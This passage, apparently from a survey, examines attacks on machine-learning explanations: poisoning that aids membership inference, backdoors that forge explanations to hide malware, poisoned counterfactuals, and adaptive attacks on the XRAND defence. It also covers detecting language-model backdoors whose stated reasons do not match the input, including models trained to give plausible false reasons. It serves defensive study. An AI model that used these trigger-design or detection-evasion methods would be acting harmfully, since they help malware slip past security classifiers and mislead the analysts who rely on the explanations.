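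However, the usual rule that a long distance suggests a member may no longer hold. In the poisoned ship example, the model probably gets the image wrong whether or not the genuine record was in the training data, because the mislabelled copies outnumber it. Including the genuine record moves the prediction part of the way back towards "ship", which would put members closer to the boundary than non-members. An attacker who kept the usual rule would then mistake members for non-members and vice versa.

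Another reason to expect a combined effect is that Chen and colleagues' poisoning works by causing overfitting in a chosen class. It might therefore make explanations leak on models that were previously safe, such as the barely overfitted census model.

For model inversion, the earlier bank example suggests a different mechanism. Rounded SHAP values reveal a customer's age more precisely when the model gives age a larger weight, so an attacker who poisoned the data to raise that weight would make every report reveal age more precisely. This would affect even customers whose records the bank never trained on. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) describes an earlier attack with a similar aim that doesn't use explanations, in which poisoning turns the target into a model that the attacker knows how to invert.

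### An experiment that would test it

A researcher could measure the same attack's success in four conditions, with clean or poisoned training data, each with and without explanations. The invented figures below give the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2% | 5% |
| Poisoned data | 40% | 60% |

Here explanations add 3 percentage points on clean data and 20 on poisoned data. The combined effect is the difference, 17 points. In the notation of Oksuz and colleagues, this is the marginal leakage Δ on the poisoned model minus Δ on the clean one. If explanations added 3 points in both rows, poisoning and explanations would both be dangerous, but neither would make the other worse.

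The attacker needs surrogate models trained with the same poison, and the researcher should tune the attack separately for each condition, since poisoning may reverse the meaning of some signals. The whole test is also worth running on both a service that returns scores and one that returns only labels, because explanations probably matter much more when the attacker sees only labels.

The fraud-detection study would be a convenient starting point for work on malware because it uses TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models. But it tests its attack on only about 600 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be less than one record. Tramèr and colleagues' design solves this by training 128 models and leaving each of the 250 targets out of about half of them. That gives about 16,000 non-member trials, so a 0.1% rate would be about 16 false positives. Tree models train quickly,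 so training 128 of them should take modest compute.

### Backdoors that forge the explanation

Other attackers want the explanation to be wrong. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, built backdoors that control what a model appears to rely on. In one version, the trigger makes the model show an explanation the attacker chose, while the prediction stays correct. In another, which they call a red herring, the trigger changes the prediction and makes the explanation point to something harmless. A third version changes the prediction but keeps the explanation the input would have received without the trigger.

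The red herring was tested on a neural network that detects Android malware. The trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. The detector classified every piece of malware with the trigger as harmless, and the ten most important features in its explanation were almost always the ten harmless ones that the attackers had chosen. On apps without the trigger, the detector performed about as well as before. An analyst who checked the explanation would have seen apparently good reasons to trust the verdict.

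To achieve this, the attacker changes what the model is trained to minimise:

L = (1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (difference between the explanation and the one the attacker wants)

In the Android test, λ was 0.8, so the explanation term had most of the weight. Ordinary training has only the first term, and nobody can add the second by submitting files. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, the published version of the work, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger explicitly assume that the attacker controls the training process. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020), which combines poisoned images with special loss functions, makes the same assumption. In *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) also manipulate the model directly, to fool explainers that have access only to its inputs and outputs.

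These attacks therefore mainly threaten owners who outsource training or start from someone else's model. Comparing two kinds of explanation may catch some of these attacks, since Noppel and colleagues found that a backdoor built to fool one explanation method often didn't fool another. They think an attacker could target several methods at once, but didn't test this.

By contrast, explanations of image classifiers tend to highlight the trigger of an ordinary backdoor, planted only through data, because the trigger is what changed the prediction. SHAP values for malware with a trigger should likewise show the trigger's features pushing the score towards goodware, which might alert an analyst if the trigger is conspicuous. A blended trigger uses values that are common in real goodware, so an accurate explanation of it could look normal, and the attacker might get much of the benefit of a red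 herring without touching the training software. None of the malware studies described earlier tested this.

### What an attacker can change with data alone

In their 2024 survey, Noppel and Wressnegger mention one way to alter explanations through training data alone, which is to surround the target record with poisoned ones. They consider this a lot of effort even for a few targets. Counterfactuals seem easier to change because an attacker only has to move the decision boundary.

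In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned training data to make it harder for people to reverse an unfavourable decision. Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant the same result as the past applicant with the nearest income. An applicant with an income of 30 was refused, and the nearest approved applicant has an income of 50. The boundary is at 40, so the refused applicant needs 10 more. If an attacker adds a record with an income of 40, labelled "refused", the boundary moves to 45 and the applicant needs 15 more.

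On more complex models, the attacker requests counterfactuals for refused applicants who are close to approval, then adds records at those counterfactuals, or slightly beyond them, and labels them as refusals. The attacker needs the model's predictions and a way to generate counterfactuals, but no knowledge of the model's internals. Artelt and colleagues could also target one group, such as applicants of one sex, to widen the gap between groups, though this often took more poisoned records. Two standard outlier filters did not reliably detect the added records.

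The attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. Making the recommended changes more demanding for everyone generally took 10% poisoned data for two of the counterfactual methods, 20% for a third and 40% for FACE, which looks for realistic paths to approval. Even at 40%, FACE's recommendations were sometimes no more demanding than before. The attacker must also control labels. If a lender has 1,000 past loans and labels them by whether the borrower repaid, poisoning 10% of them would require the attacker to take out roughly 100 loans on good-looking applications and default on them.

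The resulting counterfactuals are accurate, because applicants really would have to change more to satisfy the poisoned model. Checking them against the model would therefore reveal nothing wrong. The forged explanations in Noppel and colleagues' attacks, however, misdescribe the model, so a good enough check could in principle expose them.

"Data poisoning" can also mean tampering with the explainer's data instead of the model's. Baniecki and Biecek use the term for attacks on the reference records from which SHAP computes its averages. In the linear example, a customer aged 50 gets 5 points for age because the average age in the reference data is 40. If that data holds 100 people and someone adds 25 records with an age of 90, the average rises to 50 and the customer gets 0 points for age, although the model and its prediction haven't changed. An outsider could do this only if their records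 reached the reference data. If the malware company drew 100 reference files at random from a training set with 1% poison, it would pick about one poisoned file.

Poisoning can also mislead people who test whether a record was in a model's training data. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes an attack that adds records to the training data so that a test wrongly identifies a target as a member. It also proves that the better a test works on clean data, the more vulnerable it is to this attack. Someone could use the method to fabricate evidence that a company had trained a model on a particular document.

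### The goals that a worst-case threat model should list

Nguyen and colleagues let their attacker tamper almost without limit, but give it only one goal, the backdoor. A threat model that allows this much tampering should also cover other goals the attacker could pursue with it.

| Attacker's goal | What they must control | Must they control labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a backdoor | Some training records | No |
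| Learn whether one record is in the data | A few training records | Yes, in the main published attack |
| Expose the members of a class | Some training records; for the clean-label version, they must also know the feature extractor | Not in the clean-label version |
| Make other users' reports easier to invert | Probably some training records, but untested with explanations | Unknown |
| Make unfavourable decisions harder to reverse | 10% to 40% of the data in most tests | Yes |
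| Shift SHAP values without changing the model | The explainer's reference data | No |
| Make the model show a chosen false explanation | The training procedure | They control everything |

An attacker who can tamper with data "at will" could pursue every goal in the table except the last, which requires control of the training procedure. The second-to-last goal may also be out of reach if the company keeps its reference data separate. For the malware company, the backdoor is still the most realistic threat because it works with correct labels. The privacy goals become more serious if the company retrains on users' corrections. A hospital that pools records with a partner should prioritize membership inference, since the partner chooses both the records and the labels it contributes.

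## What a defence built for the worst case protects, and at what cost

To build the malware backdoor, an attacker needs to know which features push files most strongly towards goodware, and XRAND scrambles the top of the ranking of these features. Nguyen and colleagues intend this to give the attacker the wrong features while still giving customers useful explanations.

### How XRAND changes the explanations

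Before releasing any explanations, the company adds up the SHAP values of its own training files and ranks the features by how strongly they point to goodware. For each of the top k features, it then decides at random whether to swap it with one of the next τ features. With k = 10 and τ = 50, each of the top ten can swap with a feature ranked 11 to 60, and features below rank 60 keep their positions.

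A top feature keeps its place with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + τ − 1)

so a larger β means fewer swaps. When a feature does move, the company favours swaps that do little harm. An explanation is a simple linear model of how the classifier behaves near one file, and the company calculates how much each possible swap would change that model's error, averaged over the training files. It chooses a partner with probability proportional to e^(−Δ), where Δ is the average change, so a swap whose Δ is 0.7 higher is about half as likely. With 500 possible swaps and EMBER's 600,000 training files, this means calculating 300 million errors, though only once.

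The privacy budget limits β. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the swap satisfies local differential privacy for feature i if

β ≤ ε_i + ln(τ − 1) + ln(q_min)

Here ε_i is the budget for that feature, and q_min is the probability of choosing the least likely partner once the feature moves. The budgets of the k features add up to the total budget ε. Suppose all swaps do equal harm, so that each of the 50 partners has probability 1/50. A total budget of 10 gives each of ten features a budget of 1, so β can be at most 1 + ln 49 − ln 50, or 0.98. Then e^β is 2.66, and each top feature stays in place with probability 2.66/51.66, or about 5%.

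| Total ε | ε per feature | Chance that a top feature stays in place | Expected number of the top ten that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 12.9% | 1.3 |
| 40 | 4 | 52.2% | 5.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 10.0 |

If some swaps do more harm than others, q_min is smaller, and the company has to move the top features even more often to keep the same guarantee.

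The swaps apply to the summed ranking, but customers see reports on single files, so the company adjusts each report to match the new order while losing as little accuracy as possible. Suppose the linker version has swapped places with the number of sections, and their true scores in a customer's report are −0.09 and −0.02. The number of sections must now look at least as strong a sign of goodware as the linker version. If errors in either score count equally, the change that loses the least accuracy is to set both to −0.055.

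The attacker can't undo this by adding up more reports. If the number of sections looks at least as strong as the linker version in every report, it will also look at least as strong in any sum of reports, whichever files the attacker submits.

### How much the attack weakened

Nguyen and colleagues count the attack as successful when the poisoned classifier misses malware that carries the trigger and that a clean classifier would have caught. With 1% of the training data poisoned and a ten-feature trigger, the attack on LightGBM succeeded 77.8% of the time without XRAND and 10.2% of the time with XRAND at a budget of 1. On EmberNN, with a 16-feature trigger and XRAND at a budget of 10, the attack succeeded 5.3% of the time.

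The results were similar on other file types. With 1% poisoning, a budget of 10 and a trigger of 30 features, the attack succeeded 9.6% of the time on PDFs and 7% on Android apps. The PDF classifier was a random forest and the Android classifier a linear model, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one type of model.

XRAND also held up across budgets from 0.1 to 10, but if all swaps do equal harm, the chance that a top feature stays in place rises only from 2.0% to 5.2% over that range. These tests mostly compare one nearly complete shuffle with another, so they provide little evidence of how a milder shuffle would perform.

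At an attack success rate of 10.2%, about one malware file in ten still evades the classifier. Some of those files might have evaded it even without poisoning, and XRAND wouldn't prevent that.

### Whether the explanations stay useful

To check whether explanations remain faithful, Nguyen and colleagues took 20,000 files, erased the 20% of features that each explanation ranked most important, and measured how far the classifier's score moved on a log-odds scale. A good explanation picks out features whose removal moves the score a lot. At budgets of 1 and 10, XRAND's explanations did about as well as the original SHAP values.

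The test is too coarse to show much. It erases the top 20% of EMBER's 2,351 features, or about 470, while XRAND moves features only within the first 60 places of the summed ranking, so a feature that drops from third place to 45th is usually still erased. Erasing only the first ten features would be a fairer test, because a customer reading a report is more likely to look at those than at the first 470.

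The harm falls unevenly, which helps the company. XRAND disturbs the scores of the strongest signs of goodware, so a customer who wants to know why a file was flagged as malware should still see mostly accurate scores, while one who wants to know why a file passed would get a less reliable answer.

The defence may degrade explanations more when the data has fewer features. In the PDF data, if k matched the 30-feature trigger and τ was still 50, the swaps would have involved the top 80 of the 135 features. The results reported for PDFs and Android apps cover only the attack's success, not the quality of the explanations.

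### Attackers who adapt to the noise

Random noise is a weak defence if the service draws it afresh for every query, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging 100 independent answers cuts the typical error to a tenth. Oksuz and colleagues note that tests of noisy explanations often overlook this attack. XRAND prevents it by drawing the swaps once and keeping them, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

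That protection weakens if the company draws new swaps each time it retrains. Suppose the true ranking stays the same and the budget is 10. Between two draws, about 98% of the top ten features change their displayed rank, but only about a third of the features ranked 11 to 60 do. An attacker who compares the two versions can narrow 60 candidates to about 27, including nearly all of the true top ten. Formally, the budgets add up, so twelve draws at a budget of 10 amount to a budget of 120.

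An attacker who knows the method can gain something even from one draw. At a budget of 10, the displayed top ten contains on average half a feature from the true top ten, because the rest have moved down. Ten features picked at random from displayed ranks 11 to 60 would include about two of the true top ten. In the reported tests, however, the attacker treats the displayed ranking as the true one.

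Nguyen and colleagues also set k equal to the size of the attacker's trigger, which a real company wouldn't know. If the company shuffled the top 10 features and the attacker used the displayed top 30, about 24 of the 30 would be features the attacker wanted. The missing ones would all come from the ten strongest, so XRAND would still have some effect, but probably less than in the tests.

The adjustment of individual reports might also reveal the swaps. When the true scores conflict with the required order, the best permitted explanation lies at the limit of that order, where some scores are tied. In the earlier example, the linker version and the number of sections both ended up at −0.055. An attacker who saw the same two features tied in report after report could guess that they had been swapped. The privacy proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the random swaps, and the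 adjustment starts from the file's true SHAP values, which have no privacy protection.

Some attackers barely need the feature ranking. Severi and colleagues' constrained attacker could alter only 17 features, and an attacker who uses all 17 does not need to know which matter most. That attacker might still want help choosing the values, but Tian and colleagues chose theirs by counting how often each value occurs. The XRAND experiments also do not include an attacker who ranks the features on a surrogate model, although that attack worked well against LightGBM in Severi and colleagues' tests.

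Testing a defence against a strong attacker doesn't show that it stops every weaker one, whereas a proof would. The XRAND tests gave the attacker great freedom to tamper but only one way to choose the trigger, which depended on the noisy reports.

### From noisy explanations to guarantees about verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues also offer two guarantees about the classifier's verdicts. If these guarantees held, they would matter more than the experiments, because they would apply to attacks nobody has tried.

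One guarantee concerns the amount of poison. Like the certificates described earlier, it relies on voting: the company trains many models on random samples of its data and calculates how many added files it would take to change the majority verdict on a given program. It does this for its own data, then again after adding users' files, and subtracts:

r = r_own − r_all

If the verdict could withstand 40 added files at first and 25 afterwards, r is 15.

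This guarantee assumes that the attacker can't access the company's own data, but the threat model doesn't rule that out. An attacker with access might lower both figures by the same amount, which would leave r unchanged.

It is also unclear what r means. Nguyen and colleagues introduce it as the amount of poison that the classifier can withstand, but their proof treats it as the least amount already present in users' files. If users' files are clean, r should be close to zero by the second definition, but by the first, that would mean the classifier has no protection at all.

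Even as a count of poisoned files, r is unreliable. For a given lead in the vote, the number of added files that a verdict can withstand grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If the company has 500,000 files of its own and adds 100,000 clean ones from users, and the lead stays the same, that number rises from 40 to 48 and r is −8. A batch of harmless but unusual programs could also split the vote and make r positive without any poison.

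The noise in the explanations doesn't appear in this formula and affects the result only by misleading the attacker. In the experiments, the attacker built 6,000 poisoned files from noisy explanations, and stricter budgets left more verdicts certified. This suggests that a badly chosen trigger does less damage, but an attacker who chose the trigger using a surrogate model would not be misled by the noise.

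The other guarantee says that a trigger below a certain size can't change a verdict. It builds on PixelDP, an established method that adds random noise to the classifier's input and proves that no change smaller than μ can alter the average verdict enough to flip it. The noise has to be large enough to mask the change. Nguyen and colleagues set its standard deviation at

σ = Δμ/ε

In PixelDP, Δ is the most that a one-unit change to the input can alter the quantity that receives the noise. In XRAND, Δ is the average amount by which the company has altered the SHAP scores, which doesn't measure how a trigger alters a file. If the company left its explanations unchanged, Δ would be zero, and the formula would certify the classifier against triggers of any size with no noise. That can't be right, since the backdoor succeeded 77.8% of the time when the explanations were unchanged.

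Nguyen and colleagues argue that some amount of noise in the input must give the same privacy as the noise in the explanations. That may be true, but the company would then have to add that noise to the input, and any robustness would come from the input noise. They report certified accuracy of 89% to 90% at budgets between 0.1 and 1, and 50% with an alternative method. Because of the problem with Δ, the higher figures are poor evidence that the classifier resists triggers.

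XRAND's theory therefore supports a claim about the hidden ranking but not about the classifier's verdicts. The evidence that XRAND protects the verdicts is a drop in the success of one attack, which used the noisy reports as intended.

### Protecting the training records

XRAND wouldn't be the obvious choice for a hospital, whose main concern is the privacy of the people in its data. Oksuz and colleagues consider differentially private training the strongest general way to limit what a model reveals about individual training records. In this method, the model's owner caps each record's influence on each update and adds random noise.

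This protection extends to explanations. As Patel and colleagues observed, a calculation that uses only a differentially private model can't reveal more about the training data than the model's guarantee permits. This holds whether the service releases the explanation, an attacker derives it from a surrogate, or the owner publishes a simplified copy of the model. The guarantee doesn't cover explanations that go back to the training data. For example, a service that returns the most similar training records reveals those records, however strong the model's guarantee is.

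A defence built for the worst case can have serious drawbacks. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained networks to use recordings of brain activity to predict whether a person's eyes were open, and Wi-Fi signals to predict which building someone was in.

| | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, brain activity | 96% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 82% |
| Model's accuracy, Wi-Fi | 100% | 86% | 81% | 75% | 40% |
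| Membership attack's accuracy without counterfactuals, brain activity | 58% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 26% |
| Membership attack's accuracy with counterfactuals, brain activity | 77% | 68% | 74% | 79% | 43% |

Some of the attack figures are well below 50%, probably because the test data had unequal numbers of members and non-members, so they are hard to interpret on their own. But counterfactuals helped the attacker at every budget. At a budget of 3, the attack with counterfactuals was about as accurate as it was against the unprotected model.

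This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, because a budget of 3 lets an attacker identify members at up to about 20 times the rate at which they wrongly flag non-members. At a budget of 1, the factor is 2.7. An owner who sees a low attack rate without explanations and concludes that a budget of 3 is safe could find that the rate rises after switching explanations on.

Training on fewer records is another option, since a record left out of training can't be a member. Ezzeddine and colleagues built the training set in rounds, adding the records for which the model's predictions were least certain. On the Wi-Fi data, 10% of the available records were enough to match the full model's accuracy. But the records used for training get no guarantee, and on the brain data the method needed 77% of those available.

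Starting from a pretrained model can greatly reduce what must be given up for privacy. In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned pretrained image models and attacked their explanations. For each image, they summed the absolute values of the attributions and compared the total with totals from models trained with and without that image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack on gradient explanations identified about 9% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and about 21% on a set of food photographs. With an approximation to SHAP, it identified only 0.6% on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version identified more than a strong attack based on the model's loss, which found 5.4%.

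When Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with differential privacy, at privacy budgets from 0.5 to 8, the attack did little better than guessing and the models remained accurate. The added noise probably reduced accuracy less here because the models had learned most of what they needed before fine-tuning. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the data used for that earlier training, and the study didn't test whether the explanations were still useful. A malware company that uses decision trees also has no obvious pretrained model to start from.

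Differentially private training doesn't protect a customer whose SHAP report leaks, because that customer's record was never in the training data. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and it is little help against thousands of poisoned files.

### Changing the explanation after training

Ben Hmida and colleagues try to avoid the loss of accuracy by changing only what the service releases, not the model. For explanation methods with no settings to adjust, they limit extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and add random noise. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, they search for settings that leak less, for instance by scoring an image in fewer, larger pieces.

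The table shows the share of members that the attack found on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The private training used a privacy budget of 8 and reduced model utility by 10%.

| Explanation | No defence | Changed explanations | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 10.38% | 0.84% | 0.19% |
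| ProtoDash (representative examples) | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

Private training hardly helped with ProtoDash or Anchors. A privacy budget of 8 allows an attack's true-positive rate to be almost 3,000 times its false-positive rate, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the guarantee places no limit on the true-positive rate. As discussed earlier, the attack may also have been partly detecting a difference between data sources, which there is no reason to expect private training to hide.

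The changed explanations come with no guarantee against leakage. Ben Hmida and colleagues chose the settings that best defeated their own attack and then measured leakage with the same attack, so a different attack might work better.

Their claim that explanations lost at most about 3.3% of their usefulness on average is weaker still. They measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. By that measure, an explanation that scored every feature zero would be perfect. On traffic-sign images, setting weak attributions to zero made one kind of gradient explanation 114% more sensitive to small changes, while adding noise alone made it 88% less sensitive. The noisy version is unlikely to have been so much more useful to a person.

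Altering an explanation doesn't reliably prevent copying. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test where small, deliberate changes to image explanations reduced the accuracy of stolen copies by no more than 0.65 percentage points. They also report that counterfactuals from a generator with built-in differential privacy were much less useful for copying. Noise works only if it removes the information a particular attack uses, and it may still leave enough for a different attack.

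### The routes that each defence leaves open

Protecting one output can leave the same information available in another. The MemGuard defence alters a model's confidence scores to confuse membership attacks, but it doesn't change the explanations. Liu and colleagues used explanations to attack a model protected by MemGuard and still achieved an AUC between 0.872 and 0.885. A company that adds noise to its explanations but still releases exact scores can likewise leak the information through those scores.

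| Defence | What it protects | Routes to an explanation that it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAND | The ranking of the top features | Released by the service | Rankings from a surrogate; copying and privacy attacks are untested |
| Differentially private training | Individual training records | Any, if the explanation uses only the trained model | The model itself and the records in customers' queries |
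| Clipping, masking and noise | Membership in the training data | Released by the service | Explanations that attackers derive; copying and inversion are untested |
| MemGuard | Membership, as revealed by scores | None | Everything in the explanation |
| Query limits | The model, if copying it takes many queries | Released or derived, in part | Attacks with one query per record, several accounts, leaked reports |
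| Access rules and deletion of old reports | The records that reports describe | Leaked or stolen reports | Reports that customers share themselves |

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism covers all five ways of obtaining an explanation, so a company has to combine defences to match the routes its service offers. The ordinary defences at the bottom of the table may have the fewest drawbacks. Encrypting stored reports, deleting them after a few months and logging who opens them takes very little accuracy or detail away from honest customers, and no amount of noise in training could replace these measures.

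### What outsiders lose without explanations

A company that stops releasing explanations to avoid the trouble of defending them also removes a way for outsiders to notice that something is wrong with the model. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested this kind of detection on language models that label a text and give a short reason. Their defender can only send queries, has 256 clean examples, and does not know the backdoor's trigger.

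The idea is that a backdoor changes the label without giving the model a good reason for it. Suppose a film review reads "the plot drags and the jokes fall flat" and also contains a trigger that forces a positive label. If the model explains the label by mentioning "a charming, heartfelt story", none of the important words come from the review. Liu and Zou score this mismatch as

D = 1 − max(G_words, G_clause)

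where G_words is the share of the explanation's content words that appear in the text, and G_clause is its similarity to the closest clause, measured by weighted word overlap. They flag a text when D is unusually high compared with clean examples that received the same label.

They planted four kinds of backdoor in two language models, across five tasks. Before the check was applied, at least 98.7% of the texts with a trigger received the attacker's label. With the check, less than 2% received that label without being flagged on film reviews (two datasets), question types and toxic comments. On news topics, about half of the attacks with one type of trigger got past the check in one of the models. The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts and needed no queries beyond the user's own.

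The defence worked much less well when the attacker also trained the model to give plausible reasons. On news topics, with the threshold set to flag 10% of clean texts, between 69% and 92% of attacks escaped detection. Liu and Zou then added follow-up queries. They asked the model to quote its evidence and checked whether the label stayed the same when the model saw only the quotation, or the text without it. Between 46% and 63% of attacks still escaped, which is too many for an automatic filter, though the check could help people decide what to review.

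SHAP values give the defender an advantage over these written reasons, because the known ways of forging them through the model, described earlier, require control of the training procedure. A SHAP tool calculates its scores from the model's behaviour, whereas a language model learns to write its reasons, so an attacker can teach it false ones through the training examples. But nobody has shown that SHAP reports expose malware backdoors as reliably as written reasons exposed the simpler backdoors in these tests.

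The security company would lose little by withholding explanations, because it can still calculate SHAP values internally. Customers would lose their only view into the model. XRAND causes a milder form of this problem, because the features it is most likely to move down the list are the true top ones. If an attacker has used a surrogate to choose a trigger from those features, a customer wondering why a suspicious file passed may never look far enough down the list to find them.
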